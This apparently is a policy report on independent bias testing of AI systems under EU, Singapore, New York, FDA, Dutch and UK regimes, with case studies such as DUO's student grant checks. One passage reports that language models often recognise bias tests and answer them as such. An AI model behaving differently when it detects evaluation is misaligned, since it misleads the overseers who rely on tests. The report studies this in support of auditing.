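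The standard also includes a test meant to stop services from avoiding sensitive subjects. A second bank contains at least 500 ordinary questions that a service should answer, including at least 20 each on gender, age, ethnicity, occupation and health. The service may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of at least 300. But a sample of 300 may contain only about 12 questions on gender (4%), so a service that refused all of them could still pass.

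Providers can build their own question banks, so a model can pass without an independent test set. Government departments and outside testers can use the same method with their own questions. The standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then retest it. If the final test reuses those questions, the score will probably be too high.

Even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model is fair in hiring, because the questions test whether its output contains discriminatory content, not whether it scores two equally qualified people differently. For example, a model could refuse to insult women and still recommend lower salaries for them.

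### Singapore's AI Verify and tests in several languages

In 2022 Singapore's media and technology regulator launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with free software that calculates error rates and other fairness measures for each group. The software works with conventional models that classify people or predict a number, such as a credit score. It does not set a pass mark, and its makers do not guarantee that a tested system is free from bias.

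A company normally runs AI Verify on its own computers with its own data. The Singapore government therefore supplies the method, while the company chooses the cases, the groups and the reference labels. An outside tester could use the same software with an independent test set, which would make results easier to compare. Another Singaporean toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests language models.

Singapore has done more than most countries to test in languages other than English. In late 2024 its regulator and the American organisation Humane Intelligence asked people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four language models, in English and in their own languages. Such exercises, known as red teaming, can uncover stereotypes that a translated question bank would miss, because participants know which remarks are offensive in their country. Because the participants were trying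 to provoke biased answers, the exercise does not measure how often ordinary users would see them.

Singapore's AI safety institute later led several countries in a joint test of two models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The testers used over 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. No category covered discrimination, so the results do not show whether a model treats applicants worse when they write in Malay.

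### Whether test scores predict real decisions

*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) applied ten published or purpose-built bias tests to the same ten language models. Eight tests found gender bias in occupations. On the other two, most models answered neutrally so consistently that there was almost nothing to measure. The eight tests' rankings of the models by bias agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

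The models might have been too similar to rank, so the researchers added six weaker ones. Several tests became more consistent with themselves but still did not agree with each other, which suggests that they measure different things. The sample was small, so weak agreement could have been missed, but a buyer should still not choose between models by a single bias score.

The type of task also affected the direction of bias. When models had to choose between equally good candidates, they mostly favoured women, and they chose working-class candidates in 273 of 278 decisions. But they tended to repeat stereotypes about men's and women's jobs when they wrote freely. A score on one type of task is therefore poor evidence of a model's bias on another.

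Models can often identify a bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model the same application under four names and asked it to rank them. The models ranked all four equally every time and, when asked afterwards, described the task as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also gave equal ranks when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that the models were suppressing a preference. But such a test cannot show how a model would choose between real applicants, who are never identical.

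The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. They still found no significant difference between ethnic groups. In hiring, they could rule out a penalty as large as one reported in earlier research on charitable aid, but in lending and triage they could not. Being listed first measurably improved a candidate's ranking, by about 0.11 places. A tester should vary the order, or a group that appears first more often will seem to have an advantage.

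Adding realistic details to a test can also change its result. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context about the employer. The models then favoured Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. A test with short, generic instructions would have missed this bias.

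Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million summaries that four models wrote of CVs with different names. The facts in the summaries hardly changed with the name, but the evaluative language did, mostly in extreme cases. When another model used the summaries to make hiring decisions, the changes helped some applicants and harmed others. If changing a name causes ten applicants to gain an interview and ten to lose one, the average gap is zero, although the name affected 20 decisions. Testers should therefore report how many decisions changed in each direction as well as the difference between groups.

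All these hiring studies simulated decisions, and none compared a model's score with an employer's later choices. Their results are a reason to investigate a particular model, but not evidence of whether an employer using it discriminates. The most relevant test uses the employer's own instructions, model version and output format, with realistic applications that an outside body keeps secret. The tester can also add a known bias to some of the results to check whether the method detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings and recovered 0.48 of an added difference of 0.50, but they could not reliably detect differences of 0.10 or less.

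## Testing before a system is approved for sale or use

EU law lets the providers of most hiring, credit and welfare systems assess their own products before selling them. No independent test set is known for these systems.

### Which systems an outside body assesses

Annex III to the AI Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, education and law enforcement. For almost all of these uses, the system can go on sale without anyone other than the provider having to review the test results. The provider checks its own technical documentation and its quality management system, meaning the procedures it uses to design, test and monitor its products. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

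The European Union's 2026 regulation creates codes for the kinds of system a notified body may assess. Only three of the codes concern Annex III uses, and all three are biometric: remote biometric identification, sorting people into categories by their biometric data, and emotion recognition. Remote identification means recognising people without their active involvement, as a police camera does. A selfie check that only confirms someone's identity does not count, so the five products in the US General Services Administration's study would not need a notified body on this ground.

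A biometric provider can also use the internal procedure if it has fully applied harmonised standards that cover the Act's requirements. It has to use a notified body until those standards are published, after which some providers will be able to avoid outside assessment. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

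For products that already need outside assessment, such as most diagnostic software, the notified body that assesses the product also checks the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. The 2026 regulation keeps that option, provided the manufacturer also applies standards or official specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

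| System | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, welfare, education | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote face identification, emotion recognition | Notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| The same biometric systems for police or immigration authorities | Market surveillance authority, or the provider on the same condition | 2 December 2027 |
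| AI in a medical device that needs a notified body | Notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A provider that assesses its own system must still document its testing. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the test data, the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, and the system's accuracy for specific groups of people. The provider must also keep dated and signed test reports. An authority that investigates later can check whether the provider looked for bias, but applicants and borrowers have no right to see these documents.

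### What Annex VII allows and requires

Annex VII sets out how a notified body examines a system. In a hypothetical example, the body assesses software that finds tumours in scans. According to the provider's documentation, the software misses 3% of tumours overall and 5% in women over 70.

Under point 4.3, the notified body examines the documentation and can access the provider's data sets, remotely if appropriate. It finds that the 5% figure comes from 40 women, two of whom the software missed. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 17%, so the result does not show whether the software is worse for older women.

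Point 4.4 lets the notified body ask for more evidence or more tests. For example, it could request results for another 400 women over 70 with tumours, and specify the threshold and the largest acceptable gap in advance. If the notified body is still not satisfied with the provider's tests, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate" (European Commission's text of the annex). This is the notified body's only duty to test under the procedure, and it applies only if the body itself judges the provider's tests unsatisfactory.

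Under point 4.5, the notified body can get access to the model, including its parameters, but only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking conformity. Bias can usually be tested without this access, as NIST's black-box tests show.

If the notified body finds that the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may run further tests.

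None of these provisions requires a notified body to hold an independent test set. The Act's rules on notified bodies require independence and staff who understand AI and data, but do not mention test data. The recital on access to high-quality data sets creates no duty either. A notified body may subcontract work to a laboratory with suitable data, but only if the provider agrees. The notified body can still refuse a certificate when the evidence on a group is too weak, which gives the provider a reason to cooperate.

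### The timetable and older systems

Most rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The 2026 regulation postponed them because standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

Systems already on sale get more favourable treatment. If a provider first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design, so a private employer could still be using an unassessed tool in the 2030s. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a city's welfare model, must meet the Act's requirements by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

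### The draft bias standard

In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures meant to make the standards available by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

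By October 2026 the EU had published one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management systems. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it as EN 18286. A provider that follows the standard can show that it has testing procedures, but having them is not evidence that its system treats groups equally.

The bias standard, prEN 18283, is still a draft. It opened for public comment in October 2026, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, lists a draft edition from November, so the final version is very unlikely to appear by the end of the year.

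Napolitano (2026) explains in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the draft would require a provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That list is longer than the one in the EU's discrimination directives and includes language, property and social origin. For each risk, the provider would choose and justify a measure, and set its tolerance for errors before testing. The provider would record these choices in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation.

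The draft would improve on common practice in two ways. Setting the tolerance first makes fairness hacking harder. The provider must also show that the system is acceptable, whereas common practice presumes it is until someone proves otherwise. If the final text applies this requirement as strictly as an equivalence test does, a provider could no longer pass by testing too few people.

But the provider would still choose the measure and the tolerance. The hiring system in the earlier example had equal error rates but selected group B at 0.69 times the rate of group A. Its provider could justify using error rates, and the system would pass, but an identical system might fail if its provider used selection rates. Tests of the data and the system's output would be mandatory, but tests of real-world outcomes would only be recommended. Napolitano also objects that only providers and authorities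 would see the bias profile, so rejected applicants could not challenge the choices in it.

Some critics doubt that standards bodies should make these decisions at all. According to *Standardised bias?*, these bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to decide such questions alone, but may be unable to get groups with opposed interests to agree while methods for detecting bias remain unsettled. The drafting process has also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request in November for the Commission to make that process more transparent.

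If the standard is late, providers must still comply with Article 10 but will have no harmonised standard on bias to rely on. The Commission can write common specifications as a substitute. Without either, each provider will have to make its own case that its testing was adequate.

### Who is ready to carry out assessments

It is unclear how many notified bodies EU countries have designated under the AI Act. The codes that define what each body may assess became law only in July 2026, so there has been little time to use them. A provider can search NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies, for a body with the right codes. To assess software that identifies faces in a crowd, a body would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for systems that process images and video.

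National governments have caused part of the delay. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming their AI authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries are also late appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies for AI-enabled medical devices.

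Under the 2026 regulation, notified bodies that already assess regulated products may temporarily assess the AI in them too, if an authority has checked their independence and competence. This arrangement does not cover biometric systems. The bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, the temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for these products apply. Bodies that want to assess AI in medical devices therefore have reason to apply before the deadline.

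Under the regulation, the Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment these systems need. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and the provider pays that body directly.

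Few systems are likely to fall under this arrangement. A company that builds a hiring tool on its own language model would come under the AI Office's supervision but would still carry out its own assessment of the tool, because hiring systems do not need to be assessed by a notified body. The main candidates are biometric systems, such as an emotion recognition feature on a large platform.

### New York City's hiring audits

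New York City requires outside audits of automated hiring and promotion tools, which EU providers assess themselves. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor cannot have helped to develop or distribute the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

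The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest rate to get the impact ratio, as in the four-fifths rule. The law does not require results by age or disability, and it does not require error rates, which would need reference labels.

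Audits normally use historical data from employers' use of the tool. An employer can rely on data pooled from other employers if it contributes its own or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data, and the summary must explain where that data came from. The law does not require anyone to withhold the test data from the vendor, so the vendor may have seen it even if the auditor is independent.

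Historical data cover people who really applied, but only those who stated their sex and ethnicity, because the city does not let auditors infer these. Pooling data from several employers increases the sample size but can hide a problem at one employer whose applicants or settings are unusual. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If 90 of 5,000 applicants are Native American, the summary must still give their number and selection rate, but readers may have to calculate the ratio themselves.

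The city's law sets no minimum impact ratio. A tool with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as the employer publishes the result, although the employer could still face a discrimination claim. The audit can therefore protect applicants mainly by making the result public.

Few employers have published audit summaries or notices to candidates. Lucas Wright and colleagues reported in 2024 that 155 student investigators had checked 391 employers and found 18 summaries and 13 notices. The researchers called this "null compliance" because they could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that gives a manager the final say may conclude that it needs no audit.

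Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for another 2024 study. They concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system, partly because it left auditors, vendors and employers to work out which tools it covered and who counted as an independent auditor.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints in about two years, and 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

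These failures show that a weak definition and weak enforcement can make an audit law ineffective. The audits themselves are technically possible, since some employers completed them. A city that copied the law could require every employer using hiring software to register it, including those that believe they are exempt, so that inspectors would know which employers to check.

### Medical device review

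In the United States, most AI-enabled medical devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older product performs badly for a group but nobody has measured this, a new one can have the same weakness and still count as equivalent.

The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices recommends testing them on data that are separate from the training data and represent the intended patients. It also recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and by factors such as clinical site and equipment. These recommendations are not binding, and the FDA can accept other evidence.

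Little of this evidence becomes public. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues examined FDA documents for 692 AI devices in 2024 and found that only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. Manufacturers may have given the FDA evidence that was not published, but hospitals cannot use that evidence when choosing a device.

Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, show what can happen when regulators ask for tests on too few people. They are not AI systems, but the sample-size problem is the same. In its 2013 guidance, the FDA recommended taking 200 readings from at least ten healthy people, including at least two people with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more.

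In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests in hospital patients. When the oximeter showed an acceptable oxygen level of 92% to 96%, the blood test found a dangerously low level in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% from White patients. In January 2025 the FDA proposed studies of at least 150 people across a range of skin tones. Studies of that size would be a large improvement, but their results for any one group would still be imprecise.

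In the EU, a notified body must usually assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment under the medical device regulation. The manufacturer must specify the intended patient groups and provide clinical evidence for them, but the regulation does not list ethnic or other groups whose results must be reported separately. From August 2028, the AI Act will add requirements on data, bias and accuracy for specific groups. These will give the notified body a clearer basis for asking about a small group, such as 40 women over 70, but it will still start from the manufacturer's evidence.

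| | EU hiring system | EU medical AI | New York City hiring tool | US medical AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check before use | None required | Notified body | Independent auditor | FDA |
| Usual source of data | Provider | Manufacturer | Employers' past use | Manufacturer |
| Groups | Provider identifies those at risk | Intended patients and groups at risk | Sex, race and ethnicity | Sex, age, race and ethnicity recommended |
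| Fixed limit for bias | No | No | No | No |
| Results by group must be public | No | No | Yes | No |

The EU requires outside laboratory testing for some medical products. Before a notified body can certify a test for a high-risk infection such as HIV, an EU reference laboratory must run the test to check the manufacturer's performance claims. This requirement applies only where a reference laboratory exists for that type of test. Legislators could create a similar system for AI, in which a public laboratory holds the data and notified bodies use its results.

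### Whether outside testing should be mandatory

Supporters of mandatory testing point first to the provider's conflict of interest. Under the draft bias standard, the provider of a hiring tool would choose the measure, set the tolerance, select the data and judge the result. A careful provider might do all this well, but a buyer could not easily tell it from a careless one.

An equally good reason to test products on the same independently held data is that it makes their results comparable. The London eye-screening study ran eight products on the same patients, so a screening service can weigh Retmarker's missed cases against EyeArt's false alarms. It could not make that comparison from eight manufacturers' reports, each on a different group of patients.

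A shortage of qualified testers is the most immediate objection to requiring outside tests. Under the EU's new medical device regulation, for example, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU later extended the transition to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, partly to avoid shortages of devices. Requiring outside tests of every high-risk AI system at once could cause a similar queue. Governments could start with uses that already have a shared test set, because adding another product to an existing test takes much less work than building a new one.

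Cost is a more serious problem than official estimates suggest. In 2021 the Commission put the cost of verifying a high-risk AI system at roughly €3,000 to €7,500. Telling a 1% error rate from a 2% one requires two groups of 2,300 people each, and even the higher figure would allow less than €2 per person. A shared test set spreads the cost over many products, and public money could pay for collecting the data. But for welfare software built for one city, there may be no other product to spread the cost over.

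Testing can also delay improvements. Providers update some models several times a year, and if a corrected version waits months for a certificate, people remain exposed to the faulty one. The AI Act allows some flexibility. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment. A provider and notified body could agree on planned updates and rerun the same secret test for each one, with a limit on the number of attempts.

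Outside assessors have a conflict of interest too, because providers choose and pay them. The case of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone, shows the danger. The notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and made eight announced visits to the company between 1998 and 2008, without examining its business records or the implants. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to inspect devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. Later rules introduced unannounced audits and tests of product samples.

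The same weakness could affect AI assessments that focus on documents and quality management. Providers could pay into a common fund, and a public authority could assign the tester. The AI Office arrangement partly does this, because the Commission entrusts the work to the notified body, although the provider still pays. Publishing every result would also make it easier to notice an assessor that never finds a problem.

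Finally, a certificate can make buyers too confident. If Amsterdam's corrected welfare model had simply been certified as fair, the city might never have run the pilot that revealed a new bias. A certificate should therefore state the version and threshold tested, the number of people in each group, and the groups for which the evidence was too weak to support a conclusion. It should also list the checks the deployer needs to run on its own cases.

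The case for mandatory outside testing is strongest for face recognition, and for medical imaging where suitable archives exist. Testers can run many products on the same cases, and have found differences that matter to buyers. A general requirement would be premature for hiring, credit and welfare, because nobody yet has a suitable shared test set. Governments could begin by requiring providers to give outside testers access to their systems. They could also require large deployers to commission audits on their own cases, with publication and inspections that work better than New York's.

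## Using independent data after a system is in use

An organisation that uses an AI system records the score each person received, what staff did next and sometimes how the case ended. Ex-post review relies on these records, but they rarely state a person's ethnicity, religion or disability, so a reviewer often needs independent data to find out who belongs to which group.

### What a review can see

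A test before use measures a system's output at thresholds the tester selects. A review during use can show which threshold the organisation uses, which people staff use the system on, how staff respond to its output and what happens to those people.

In South Wales, police officers can photograph someone with a phone and compare the face with custody pictures. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, gives the force's figures for 2025. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people officers scanned, but about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested. Officers scanned only 257 adults and 14 children, but if the expected share were 11%, about 30 of them would have been from ethnic minorities, give or take about 5. The actual number was about 65.

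A laboratory test of the software cannot reveal disparities in whom officers scan, because officers make that choice before the software receives a picture. The figures do not explain the officers' choices, and arrests are a doubtful benchmark because they also depend on police decisions. The force says it is reviewing its approach.

A review can also examine the consequences of an error. London's police wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, with live face recognition. Liberty Investigates reports that he says they held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. A laboratory test would count this as one false positive, just like an alert that an officer dismissed at a glance.

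### Whom a review misses

People who don't know that a system judged them are unlikely to complain about it, and even those who do know may not suspect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that people can rarely tell why a system made a particular decision about them. A rejected job applicant, for example, cannot compare their own treatment with that of the other applicants.

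In the 1980s, a British medical school sorted applications with a program based on its earlier admission decisions, and the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. Two of the school's lecturers reported the problem, which the applicants had no way to see. The fact that New York City received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years is therefore weak evidence that the tools are fair.

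From December 2027, the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. People will also be able to ask for an explanation of some decisions. This should help more people complain, but an explanation of one decision does not reveal a gap between groups.

A review also comes too late for the first people a system harms, and sometimes for many more. In the Netherlands, a biased fraud check ran for over ten years before anyone measured its effect on students from migrant families.

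### The Dutch student grant checks

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, paid a larger grant to students who lived away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a risk profile to look for students who claimed this grant while living at home. The profile gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. An employee then worked through each region's list in order of score and chose whom to check, and inspectors visited those students' homes.

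*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Dutch risk profile scored more than 350,000 students. The profile was a simple set of rules and did not use machine learning. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a profile like this might not need a conformity assessment today, but equality law still applies to it.

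DUO had recorded each student's education, age, risk category and the result of any visit, but not their ethnicity or migration background. After journalists reported in June 2023 that the checks mostly affected students from ethnic minorities, a spokesman said DUO did not know students' backgrounds and did not select on that basis, according to DutchNews.nl (2023). That may well have been true, but a neutral rule can still discriminate indirectly through its effect.

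Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) notes that early evidence about students' backgrounds came from surnames and personal assessments. The education ministry then hired the accounting firm PwC, which had only migration statistics by postcode and so could not establish with full certainty that DUO had treated equal cases equally.

Better data came from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. DUO had engaged Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, whose *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) describes the design. Statistics Netherlands supplied the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients as totals for 1,401 groups, such as students in one risk category or students whom DUO had selected for a check. It gave totals only for groups of more than ten people and rounded them to the nearest ten.

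A student counted as having a non-European migration background if the student or a parent was born outside Europe. Students whose grandparents had migrated counted as Dutch, so the audit could not detect bias against them.

The auditors compared the make-up of the student population at each stage of the process, which showed where the disparity arose. The table shows their 2014 results.

| Stage | Share of students with a non-European background | Likelihood of reaching this stage, compared with students of Dutch origin |
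|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 22.0% | – |
| High risk according to the profile | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Selected for a check | 63.2% | 6.2 times |

DUO selected 2,810 of the 248,650 recipients for a check, including about 3.2% of students with a non-European background and 0.5% of students of Dutch origin.

Type of education and distance from parents acted as proxies for migration background. In the lowest level of vocational education, 63.3% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at universities. The share was 42.1% among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% among those who lived at least 50 kilometres away. The profile also treated younger students as riskier. Students with a non-European background were older on average, so this offset part of the other two effects, but not all of it.

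Most of the disparity arose after the profile had rated the students. Among those rated high risk, employees were still 5.5 times as likely to choose a student with a non-European background as a student of Dutch origin. A test of the profile alone would have found the twofold difference but missed the disparity in employees' choices.

Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual employees were prejudiced, but did not investigate how the disparity arose. The instructions given to employees may have contributed, since these excluded student houses from visits, and registration at a relative's address was one of the grounds for a visit. A lawyer for several of the students told reporters that students from ethnic minorities are more likely to live with a brother or an aunt.

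A reviewer who looked only at the 2019 risk ratings could easily have missed the problem. That year, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk (0.9 times as likely). This was because DUO often had no address for the parents of students born outside Europe, and the profile put these students in a separate "unknown" category. Employees still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

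### Whether DUO could have justified the difference

DUO might have argued that it checked students with a non-European background more often because they misused the grant more often. They were 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check and 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found no misuse, so a check on one of them was, by a rough calculation, half as likely to end without a finding of misuse. Someone who looked only at that last figure might conclude that the checks were harder on students of Dutch origin.

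But the inspectors' findings are unreliable reference labels. About 6,000 students appealed and 20% won, and students won a quarter of almost 1,500 court cases, according to DutchNews.nl. DUO had also selected random samples of students for checks in 2014 and 2017, but these were too small for Algorithm Audit to determine whether the groups misused the grant at different rates.

At the last stage, DUO upheld objections to findings of misuse equally often whatever the student's origin, but students with a non-European background made up 79% to 85% of those who objected, depending on the year. A reviewer who examined only the objections would have found equal treatment, even though the earlier stages were heavily biased.

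### What followed

The education minister stopped the use of the risk profile soon after the journalists' reports and told DUO to select students at random, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. On 1 March 2024, the minister and the head of DUO apologised for indirect discrimination, two months before Statistics Netherlands delivered the data used to measure it. That year the government also announced a €61 million compensation plan.

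In 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism cited the DUO case when it recommended that public bodies stop using data-driven profiling in their services, according to Cursor's *State Commission*. Ending such profiling would prevent a repeat of the DUO case, but the Amsterdam experience suggests that selection by people also needs checking.

Few organisations can get linked data from a statistics office, so Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, tested a method that needs no record of anyone's group. Software repeatedly splits the people in the data into clusters to find any that a system treats differently. It then checks the differences on data it did not use to form the clusters, correcting for multiple comparisons. In the DUO data, the cluster most often rated high risk contained many vocational students who lived close to their parents, which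 matched the known disparity. Someone still has to recognise which protected group a cluster might represent and find evidence that it does.

### The aftermath of the British police tests

The British findings, unlike the Dutch ones, existed well before the public or the data protection regulator knew about them. A National Physical Laboratory review found that the software on the Police National Database was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Police chiefs learned of this bias in September 2024, according to internal documents seen by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian.

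The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

These figures do not measure how many useful leads the police lost. At the more recent rate of about 25,000 searches a month, a fall of 42 percentage points would mean about 10,500 fewer searches a month with a possible match. Some of those matches would have been the right person and others strangers. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct matches only from 99% to 92%. But the test used good photographs, and the police may have lost a larger share of true matches with blurred photographs.

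The police could have found out by checking how investigations ended for a random sample of the searches that no longer returned a match. No such check is known. Without one, the forces' complaint shows only that they had fewer names to investigate.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police during this period. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO about the bias until late November 2025. The Home Office published the later test of the same software in December, more than a year after the chiefs had learned of the problem.

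Essex Police, by contrast, responded to evidence of possible bias in their live system by pausing it before an ICO audit, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). One force can stop using its own street cameras more easily than the whole country can stop using a shared database, but the chiefs could have kept the higher threshold while they investigated.

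The government wrote in the Home Office's summary of the Cognitec test that the police were confident that training and established procedures protected the public from the bias. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The inspectorate's findings, published in November 2026, give less reason for confidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), again relaying the Guardian, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries. Some did too little to corroborate matches before acting on them. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action.

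The inspectorate also found that officers had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The laboratory's test included neither, so its error rates may not apply to these searches.

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to Liberty Investigates, but nobody knows how many people they questioned after a wrong match. If investigators treat matches as evidence and nobody records the outcome, a lack of reports does not show that no wrongful arrests happened.

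The ICO has audited facial recognition at five police forces. In *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, Muncaster (2026) reports that the regulator told forces to check that their systems are accurate and to reduce the risk of bias. The forces accepted all 107 of its recommendations at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. But when it audited South Wales and Gwent Police, the ICO (2025) explained that its audits focus on governance and the use of personal information and do not assess the technology in detail. A force could therefore do well in such an audit even if no one had measured how often its real searches lead to the wrong person in each ethnic group.

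It is unclear whether the police have replaced Cognitec's software. The Home Office expected Idemia's software to come into use in 2026, as part of a new national matching service. The inspectorate's report in November still described an algorithm that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This suggests the inspectors were examining Cognitec's software, but they could have been relying on the earlier test results. The police should publish the name, version and threshold of the software they use, so that outsiders know which of the laboratory's results apply.

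In December 2025 the government began consulting on a new legal framework and proposed a body to oversee police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. To prevent a repeat of what happened in 2024, this body would need to receive test results when the police do, and have the power to stop a change of threshold until the police had shown how the change would affect each group.

### What regulators and equality bodies can demand

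The EU's market surveillance authorities have strong powers on paper. Article 74 of the AI Act gives them full access, where necessary, to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can demand the source code if other checks are not enough. If a high-risk system endangers fundamental rights, the authority can order the provider to correct it or withdraw it from the market.

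Article 77 extends some of this access to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including many equality bodies. In a hypothetical case, an equality body receives complaints that a recruitment tool rejects older women. It asks the market surveillance authority for the provider's test reports and finds separate results for women and for people over 50, but none for women over 50. Because the documents are not enough to determine whether the tool discriminates against older women, the equality body submits a reasoned request for a test. The authority must then organise one within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely.

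The Act does not specify whose data the authority should use for this test. The authority would need an independent test set with enough older women. For a test by ethnicity, religion or disability, it would also need a legal basis other than Article 4a, which covers only providers and deployers.

Access to a provider's data also has limited value when the bias arises from how the deployer uses the system. In the DUO case, the largest disparity came from employees' choices, which appeared only in the agency's records. An equality body investigating such a case needs those records as well. Two EU directives adopted in 2024 help by requiring member states to let equality bodies conduct inquiries and obtain information. Member states had until June 2026 to put the directives into national law.

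These powers will be hard to use until the high-risk rules apply, because providers do not have to produce most of the documentation before then.

### Who has to prove discrimination

In most discrimination cases, the organisation that made the decision holds the evidence. EU law therefore divides the burden of proof. The claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The organisation must then prove that it did not discriminate, for example by showing that the difference had another cause or that the practice was justified. The rule does not apply to criminal proceedings.

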